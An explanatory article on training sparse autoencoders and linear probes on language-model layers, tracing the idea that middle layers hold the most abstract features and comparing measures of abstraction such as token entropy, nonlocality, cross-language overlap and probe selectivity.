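# Training sparse autoencoders on intermediate layers, and whether middle layers hold more abstract features

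## Layers, features and the origin of the middle-layer idea

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can understand. Most of this work is on large language models, though people have also applied SAEs to image and biological models. A large network processes its input through a series of layers, and an SAE normally takes its data from just one of them, so its user has to choose which. Many choose a layer near the middle because they expect to find the network's most abstract features there, the ones that respond to a meaning or a relation regardless of wording. That expectation can be traced to a fairly informal origin.

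### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For example, "Trending" may become "Trend" and "ing". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers called the token's embedding) and passes the vectors through its layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "ing" can include the information that "Trend" came just before it. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately, and its individual units are the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next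 token.

An activation is the vector a network holds at one layer for one token. Because networks have different numbers of layers, it is convenient to give a layer's position as its relative depth, a fraction from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Early, middle and late layers are roughly the first, second and last thirds of the network.

In a transformer, a layer adds to the running vector and does not replace it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the computation that layer performs, then, in the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),

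$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

so that the final vector is the original embedding plus the contribution of every layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

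The residual stream halfway through a model contains what the middle layers have just computed, along with much that earlier layers wrote, so an SAE trained there may well find a feature from the second layer. The stream also carries information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in later layers. They expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

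### Features and superposition

It is hard to tell what an activation contains by examining its numbers, or the neurons, one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the connecting weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

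Researchers usually look for features, meaning directions in activation space that each represent one property of the input or of the coming output. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. If several features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present at strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, a linear representation stores them as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. The storage is linear, but the model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to detect, for example, that a clause describes music.

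The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards one in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large model would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They advised against becoming attached to any of the three.

A space of $D$ dimensions holds only $D$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because sparse features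 are seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Given five features, two dimensions and dense data, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the data became sparser, networks began to store extra features with some overlap, often starting with pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Purely linear networks never did this, because they had no ReLU at the output to filter out interference from the overlap by replacing negative numbers with zero. Superposition therefore occurs in at least some networks, although Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the result would carry over to real ones.

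### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without changing the model. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. In an SAE, the hidden layer can be wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be active on any one example (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). These units are called latents. Many papers call them features, which blurs the difference between what the SAE produces and what its user hopes it has found.

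The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained at the AI company Anthropic is a standard one. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes the strength of each latent $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i).$$

The decoder gives each latent a direction $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ in activation space and adds the directions up in proportion to those strengths:

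$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|.$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most latents to zero. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents on each token.

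In a small example, the activations have two numbers and the SAE has three latents. The decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, all of length 1. The encoder uses the same three vectors, the biases are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The encoder takes the dot product with each direction and gets 2, 0 and −1.2. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, leaving latents of 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$ exactly, and the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

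Latent strengths of 2.6, 0.8 and 1 would also rebuild $(2, 0)$ exactly, so the squared error is zero for both answers. The penalty distinguishes them, because it is 0.44 for this answer and 0.2 for the simpler one.

If features 1 and 3 occur together, at strengths 2 and 1, the activation is $(1.4, -0.8)$ and the dot products are 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2. Only latent 1 is active, at 1.4, so the reconstruction $(1.4, 0)$ misses feature 3. The squared error is 0.64 and the loss rises to 0.78. This interference is why the method depends on features being rare. The penalty also has a smaller side effect. In the first case, a strength of 1.95 would give a slightly lower total loss than the true value of 2, so training tends to make latents underestimate feature strengths. Templeton and colleagues list this "shrinkage" among the method's faults.

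Real SAEs differ from this one mainly in size. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods of finding sparse codes. They chose the simple encoder partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot use.

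### Where the middle-layer idea came from

The idea that features grow more abstract with depth predates language models of this kind. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus found that features in an image classifier responded to corners and edges at layer 2 and to whole objects by layer 5. *Network Dissection* (2017) later confirmed the trend by counting detectors for each type of concept. Abstraction in these classifiers rises towards the top layers rather than peaking in the middle, which makes sense for a network that outputs the name of an object.

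*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, June 2022) gave the account that later work on SAEs took up, describing three rough zones in Anthropic's models. Early layers "de-tokenize", turning word pieces into fairly concrete units such as a whole word, a set phrase or a word in a particular language. Middle layers handle more abstract ideas. Late layers "re-tokenize", turning concepts back into the tokens the model must output.

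Their examples make the account plausible. One early neuron fired on the "ing" of "Trending". Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none responded to it in English. In the middle layers, one neuron fired on numbers, written as digits or words, only when they counted people. Near the output, a neuron fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", which helps spell out "stragglers" piece by piece.

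The zones were a by-product of work on a new activation function for MLP neurons, the softmax linear unit, in which large values suppress small ones. The function was meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues tested it in a blinded comparison of 600 neurons from models of 1 to 64 layers. One of the authors spent a minute or two per neuron reading text snippets where it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%.

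That experiment scored whether a neuron had a ready explanation. It did not grade how abstract the explanations were or compare their abstractness across layers, so it is not evidence for or against the three zones. The three-zone account came from a separate, open-ended look at neurons in the models of 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The authors said this work was neither rigorous nor systematic, and they called the resulting picture "very preliminary". They gave no counts by depth and no boundaries between zones. They have since lost some confidence in the rating test, because a neuron's strong firings reveal little about what it does when it fires weakly.

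Quick inspection may also miss the more abstract neurons. The gain from the new function shrank in the 64-layer model, where 42% of neurons were judged interpretable against 33% without it. One explanation given in the paper is that larger models have more sophisticated neurons, which a reader cannot identify in two minutes. If so, the method would tend to overlook the neurons that matter most to the middle-layer idea. The results also concern MLP neurons in models with an altered architecture, whereas most SAE users who cite the idea want to know about directions in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer.

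Later experiments have strengthened parts of the account, mainly those about early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives evidence that language models assemble whole words from word pieces as a core step of their processing. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced that step for English to layer 1 of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. They swapped activations between paired runs to isolate each component's contribution, and found that attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

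In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, but doing so across most of the depth did little damage. Overall, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Based on this and other measurements, the paper proposed four stages with fuzzy boundaries: detokenization, "feature engineering", turning features into candidate predictions, and a final sharpening.

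The results fit the 2022 account well, but deleting a layer measures only how much the output depends on it, not how abstract its contents are. Lad and colleagues rely on earlier literature for their claim that features become increasingly abstract during feature engineering. They place that stage in the early to middle layers, and the conversion of features into predictions from about the halfway point onward. On their account, layers somewhat before the middle might be a better place to look for abstract features than the exact middle.

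### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The location of abstract features is a fact about the network, but the best layer for training an SAE also depends on how well the SAE works on that layer's activations and on what its user wants to do with the latents.

The answers can differ for several reasons. A feature may remain available at many depths after the layer that computed it, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added. An SAE may also fail to recover a feature that is present, since its reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. In one large evaluation with 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers that used an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations, and Peng and colleagues suggest this loss of information as a reason. A low training loss does not prove that the latents are meaningful, let alone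 abstract, because the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with little latent activity.

Finding abstract features at a single layer does not show where they are most common either. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they expected abstract features there, citing *Softmax Linear Units* among other work. They found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages, and even in images. The middle layer of that model therefore does contain abstract features, but SAEs from one depth cannot show whether such features are more common there than a quarter or three quarters of the way through.

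## Defining and measuring how abstract a feature is

People who call a feature abstract may mean that it responds to one meaning in many forms, does not depend on any particular word, draws on a long stretch of context, or represents a broad category. Sometimes they mean only that a language model rated it as abstract. These properties often occur together, but a feature can have some without the others. For example, a latent that fires only on the English word "animal" represents a very broad category but depends entirely on one token. The depth at which abstraction seems to peak can therefore vary with the measure used.

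### The same response to different forms

A feature that responds to one meaning in many forms is probably closest to what most people mean by "abstract". Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept across languages and images, and some that respond both to concrete instances of something and to abstract discussion of it.

Translations offer one way to measure this. Let $A$ be the set of latents that fire anywhere in a passage, and $B$ the set that fire anywhere in its translation. Their overlap, known as intersection over union, is

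$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If 40 latents fire on the English text, 50 on the French and 30 on both, then 60 fire on at least one, and the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The overlap between unrelated passages provides a baseline, because some latents respond to things like position in the text and will fire on both passages whatever they mean.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that overlap also rises with passage length. This could mean either that stray activations accumulate or that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. The researchers compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are about the same length on average. The last sentences overlapped more in paired paragraphs, while the first sentences overlapped more in unrelated ones. Both results favour the second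 explanation, though Anthropic presents them as informal and preliminary. Comparisons between layers should still keep passage length fixed.

A feature shared across languages is not necessarily very abstract. One that responds to full stops, for example, would be common to most European languages. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* found that features shared across five languages dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. These features could be abstract, or they could respond to punctuation, digits and formatting, and the overlap alone cannot show which.

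Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, take a geometric measure from neuroscience. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a "shape" direction, $\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{red}}$, and the blue shapes give another, $\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{blue}}$. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

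$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{red}} \cdot \mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{blue}}}{\|\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{red}}\|\,\|\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{blue}}\|}.$$

A score of 1 means that the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour. The score matters in practice because it predicts how well a classifier trained only on red shapes will do on blue ones. Under mild assumptions its error rate is about

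$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue examples along the classifier's direction. If $\|\mathbf{u}_{\mathrm{blue}}\|$ is $4\sigma$, the error is about 2% at $\alpha = 1$ and 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

For simplified linear networks, Yang and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ rises steadily from layer to layer if the training targets are more abstract than the inputs. They also found that $\alpha$ for shape rises with depth in DINOv3, a large vision model. These results suggest that the last layer should be the most abstract, not a middle one. But language models learn to predict the next token, a much noisier target than a clean label, so their targets may not be more abstract than their inputs. The score is also defined for a concept that a researcher picks in advance,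 so it cannot rank the thousands of latents in an SAE.

### Independence from particular tokens

Translating or rewriting text for every latent is laborious. A cheaper approach is to count how many different tokens a latent fires on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, do this with an entropy. They collect the passages where a latent fires most strongly, add up its activation on each token in the vocabulary, and divide by the total to get each token's share $p(v)$. The token distribution entropy, in bits, is

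$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v).$$

A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322$, or about 0.47 bits. A latent with its activation spread evenly over 64 tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is about 1.4 for the first latent and 64 for the second.

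Noise also produces high entropy. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred. The SAE's latents then had no stable link to any token, and their entropy was consistently high. Any latent that fires haphazardly or mixes several unrelated concepts will also have high entropy. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness, although it rises with depth in trained models and not in randomised ones.

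The measure can also score an abstract latent too low. A latent that responds to sarcasm but fires only on the full stop at the end of the sentence would score zero. Spelling is a smaller problem. A tokenizer may have four tokens for "die" and "Die", each with and without a space in front, so a latent that fires equally on all four scores 2 bits for a single word.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) avoids the spelling problem by merging spelling variants of the same word. It measures lexical purity and the gap ratio on each latent's 20 top-activating tokens. Lexical purity is the share of those tokens that are the most frequent word. The gap ratio is $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the highest and second-highest activation values. With a deliberately strict cut-off on these measures and one further criterion, only 1.48% of the latents in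 GPT-2 Small count as single-token.

The number of token types a latent fires on is a poor measure of how broad its subject is. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied a model trained on medical records. At layer 6, the average latent fired on about 30 token types, but 92% of latents drew most of their activation from a single clinical category.

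A stronger test is to change the text and see how the latent's activation changes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this test to latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They counted a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if it was specific to reasoning, did not fire on stock phrases such as "therefore" in text with no reasoning, and kept firing when a paraphrase preserved the logic.

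They first took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation. A latent counted as token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8, and as context-dependent if $d$ was below 0.2 or the effect was not statistically significant. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates activated in response to the inserted tokens. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples consisting of misleading text without reasoning and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate the latent. No latent met all three requirements.

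Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs in particular might be biased towards surface cues. In their simplified model, an activation for reasoning contains one fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", plus a component spread over many directions because the same reasoning can be expressed in many ways. The sparsity penalty increases with each direction the SAE uses, so the SAE keeps the cue and drops most of the spread-out component, even if it has every correct direction available. The share of that component it recovers shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. If real networks behave like this, finding few abstract latents at a layer would be weak evidence that the network lacks abstract information there.

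### Dependence on wide context

A latent for sarcasm depends on much of a sentence, while a latent for the name "Robert" depends on only a token or two. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, August 2026) introduces a measure based on this difference, called Feature Nonlocality.

Suppose latent $a$ fires at position $T$ with strength $z_a$. For each position $t$ up to and including $T$, a gradient gives the sensitivity of $z_a$ to a tiny change in that token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$. Squaring its length gives the influence of that position, and dividing by the total turns the influences into shares:

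$$J_a(t) = \left\|\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|^2, \qquad p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}.$$

The nonlocality is the entropy of those shares,

$$H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t),$$

averaged over (normally) the 32 passages where the latent fires most strongly. With a window of 128 tokens, the maximum is 7 bits. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for people named Robert scores about 1 bit, equivalent to an even spread over two tokens. A latent for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.1 bits, equivalent to about 34 tokens.

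To validate the measure, Lin and colleagues reran Ma's token-insertion test on 100 candidate reasoning latents in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model. When they randomly paired a context-dependent latent with a token-driven one, the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs, depending on the layer and SAE (chance is 50%). But the two groups' averages were only 0.3 to 0.5 bits apart. A paraphrase test gave weaker support, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between nonlocality and a latent's robustness to rewording. Nonlocality is therefore useful for comparing large groups of latents but unreliable for judging a single one.

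In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, average nonlocality rises through the first half of the network and levels off around layers 13 to 16. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. This fits the idea that early layers are less abstract than middle ones, but late layers score about as high as middle ones, so nonlocality does not peak in the middle. The nonlocality of the residual stream as a whole follows a similar curve. Much of the rise may therefore come from attention mixing more of the text into each position, rather than from a change in the kind of feature the network computes.

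The measure also shows how far a latent reaches, not what it responds to. Two latents from the same layer of Gemma have almost identical machine-written descriptions, both about conditional language, but one scores 5.1 bits and the other 1.4. Lin and colleagues suggest that this can happen when one latent detects a word and the other depends on a whole passage. If so, the difference in scores is informative, but a latent that tracks something uninteresting, such as document format, could just as easily have a wide reach.

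The ranking of latents also depends on the text used. Lin and colleagues ranked the same latents on Wikipedia articles, maths problems and Python code. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.80. In Llama 3 8B, the average correlation was 0.40 at the middle layer they tested, lower than at the earlier and later ones, and only 0.53 after correcting for sampling noise. Scores also increase with window length before levelling off, so they are comparable only at a fixed length.

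### Hierarchies and ratings

Some researchers think of abstraction as position in a hierarchy, with "animal" above "dog" and "dog" above "poodle". *SAE++* (2026) uses a cascade of SAEs to sort visual concepts in multimodal models into two levels. A simple test for such a relation is whether the broader latent fires nearly every time the narrower one does. This test can fail because the sparsity penalty encourages the "dog" latent to include the "animal" direction, so the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs. A broad feature can also still depend on surface form, as a latent that fires only on the word "animal" does.

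The most flexible approach is to have a language model rate each latent. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o ten strongly activating passages for each latent and asked it to score the latent's complexity from 1, for the simplest features, to 5, for features that appear in very diverse contexts with a coherent theme. Requiring a coherent theme removes the problem that noise causes for entropy as a measure.

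*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rubric, also based on ten passages. The judge assigns level 0 if no reusable rule covers at least six passages, level 1 if a surface rule, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, explains at least eight, and level 2 if a concept is the best explanation for at least six. A latent passes only if it reaches level 2 and no surface rule alone would be enough. The judge is not told which type of SAE produced the latent, but it is shown only strong activations, which was also a weakness of the 2022 neuron ratings.

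The share of features counted as abstract also depends on the cut-offs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) combines a language model's judgement with a measure of string similarity, and sets its thresholds at the median for one representative layer. On average, about a quarter of features pass as semantic, and the share is lowest in the middle layers and higher towards both ends. This is close to the opposite of what the middle-layer idea predicts, and it disagrees with the entropy and nonlocality curves. The table gives the scores I would expect for a few invented latents.

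| What the latent responds to | Token entropy | Nonlocality | Overlap between languages | Breadth of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The English word "animal" | Low | Low | Low | High |
| A full stop in any European language | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Animals, named in any language | High | Low | High | High |
| Sarcasm in English, firing only on the closing full stop | Low | High | Low | High |
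| Random tokens | High | Unpredictable | Low | None |

### Information that is present, readable or used

People sometimes say that middle layers contain high-level information that early layers lack. Taken literally, this is impossible. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount that knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, is that for any function $t$,

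$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Processing data cannot add information about anything else. If $H_\ell$ stands for all the vectors at layer $\ell$, the network computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone. So for any property $Y$ of the input, or for the input itself,

$$I(H_{\ell+1};Y) \le I(H_\ell;Y).$$

The embeddings of a sarcastic review therefore hold at least as much information about its sarcasm as the middle layers do.

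The inequality applies to a whole layer, but an SAE usually reads one position at a time, and a single position can gain information from other positions through attention. For example, the vector at "ing" initially has no information about "Trend" and gains it later, although the vector at "Trend" had it from the start.

In most language models, later layers seem to keep all the information in earlier ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position. The proof covers standard models with smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite amount of training. If the final vectors differ, the vectors at every earlier layer must differ too. Two prompts could still produce the same vector because of rounding or, for example,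 because someone has given two tokens the same embedding. There were no such cases in billions of comparisons across six models.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly from the vectors at a single layer. Their algorithm tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the vector there, then moves to the second position, and so on. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having only one correct answer, with the difficulty being to compute it efficiently. Since the vectors at every layer identify the whole input, measuring the amount of information in each layer cannot show where abstraction happens. Claims about the middle layers have to be about the form of the information and how easy it is to read.

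Xu and colleagues formalise ease of reading by limiting the observer to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers that loss:

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X),$$

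where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without $X$.

Computation can increase this quantity. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader can use far more of it after decryption.

A similar thing can happen within one layer of a network. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two flips determine $Y$, so their mutual information with $Y$ is 1 bit. But the linear classifier with the lowest average log loss assigns $Y = 1$ a probability of 50% for every input, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the layer adds a unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals 1 only when both flips are 1, then $Y = x_1 + x_2 - 2h$. A linear classifier can now recover the full bit, even though the layer has added no information about $Y$.

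Linear readability matters for SAEs because each latent is little more than a dot product followed by a ReLU. Researchers usually test it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a layer adds to some baseline $B$, such as the word embeddings. It trains one probe on $B$ together with the layer's activations and another on $B$ together with zeros, and takes the difference in performance. A property that is already readable from $B$ therefore doesn't raise the layer's score.

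A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so evidence of use has to come from changing the activations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) did this for concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Removing only the latents shared between languages cut classifier performance to near chance across languages. This might show only that the classifiers depended on those latents, but the paper also used them to make precise changes to the models' behaviour in a translation task, which is better evidence that the models use them.

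A feature can strongly affect behaviour without being abstract. Lin and colleagues re-examined 25 latents that an earlier method had selected for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Steering the model along all 25 raised its defence rate against a new attack from 51% to 89%. But 21 of them fired almost only at the first position of an undisguised prompt and had a nonlocality of zero. Steering along only those 21 raised the rate to 91%, while steering along the four that responded to content left it at 50%.

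## Finding high-level information with layer-by-layer probes

A probe trained on one layer shows only that a simple classifier can predict some property from that layer's activations. Training the same kind of probe on every layer gives a curve over depth, and much of the evidence that middle layers hold more abstract features consists of such curves. Producing them takes far less compute than training a set of SAEs, but they are easy to misread.

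### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a statement is true. They collect several thousand statements labelled true or false, run each one through the model, and save the activations at every layer, either from one token position, usually the last, or averaged over all positions. They then train a separate probe for each layer, with the same examples and settings, and test it on statements left out of training. Finally, they plot accuracy against relative depth.

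For a category, the usual probe is a linear classifier. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the probe computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where the softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, never the model. For a quantity such as latitude, the usual choice is ridge regression, which finds the weights $w$ that minimise

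$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_{\ell,i})^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The score is then $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained probes to predict an image's category from each of the 16 main blocks of ResNet-50, a classifier. The error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, with only one tiny increase along the way. However, ResNet-50 is trained to output this category, and the error rate could change quite differently across layers for a property the network does not have to output.

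The number of examples also matters, because with fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups perfectly, whatever the labels. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) left out two scientific topics because each had fewer than 4,000 texts and some of the models had more than 4,000 dimensions.

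### When a probe does too well

Even a linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it may learn the task itself and reveal little about what the layer has computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to category 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success.

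Accounting for selectivity can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and Liang found that probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but considerably more selective on the second. This may be because early layers preserve each word's identity more clearly, which makes memorising easier.

Probe error can also fall from layer to layer in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before any training, and the error fell from 8% to 2% across its randomly weighted layers. Random nonlinear combinations of the input are often easier for a linear probe to use than the raw input. Probing an untrained copy of the network therefore gives a useful baseline.

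Another baseline is how well the text alone predicts the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor, and estimates it by training a predictor on simple surface features such as short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. Garg then reports the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

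Sometimes the text alone predicts an attribute so well that a probe's success means very little. Earlier researchers trained probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but Garg reached 92–98% using word and letter sequences from the conversations. The model may still represent its user, but this dataset cannot be used to tell, because the conversations came from role play designed to reveal these attributes.

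The floor and ceiling are the same for every layer, so this correction does not change which layer scores highest. It shows whether surface cues could explain the scores across all layers, and it helps with comparisons between datasets. In one of Garg's controlled tasks, a change in the data lowered a probe's $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling as before, so the lower $R^2$ is not evidence of a worse representation.

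A low score can also mislead. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 74%, below the 80% that Garg obtained using only which player had placed each disc. When other researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The first probe failed because its labels used the discs' colors, while the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

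### The order of BERT's layers

The best-known claim about the order of layers concerns BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole passage at once and learns mainly by filling in missing words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested the 24-layer version on eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing). They used two measures rather than simply probing each layer in isolation, because the information for one example may be spread over several layers.

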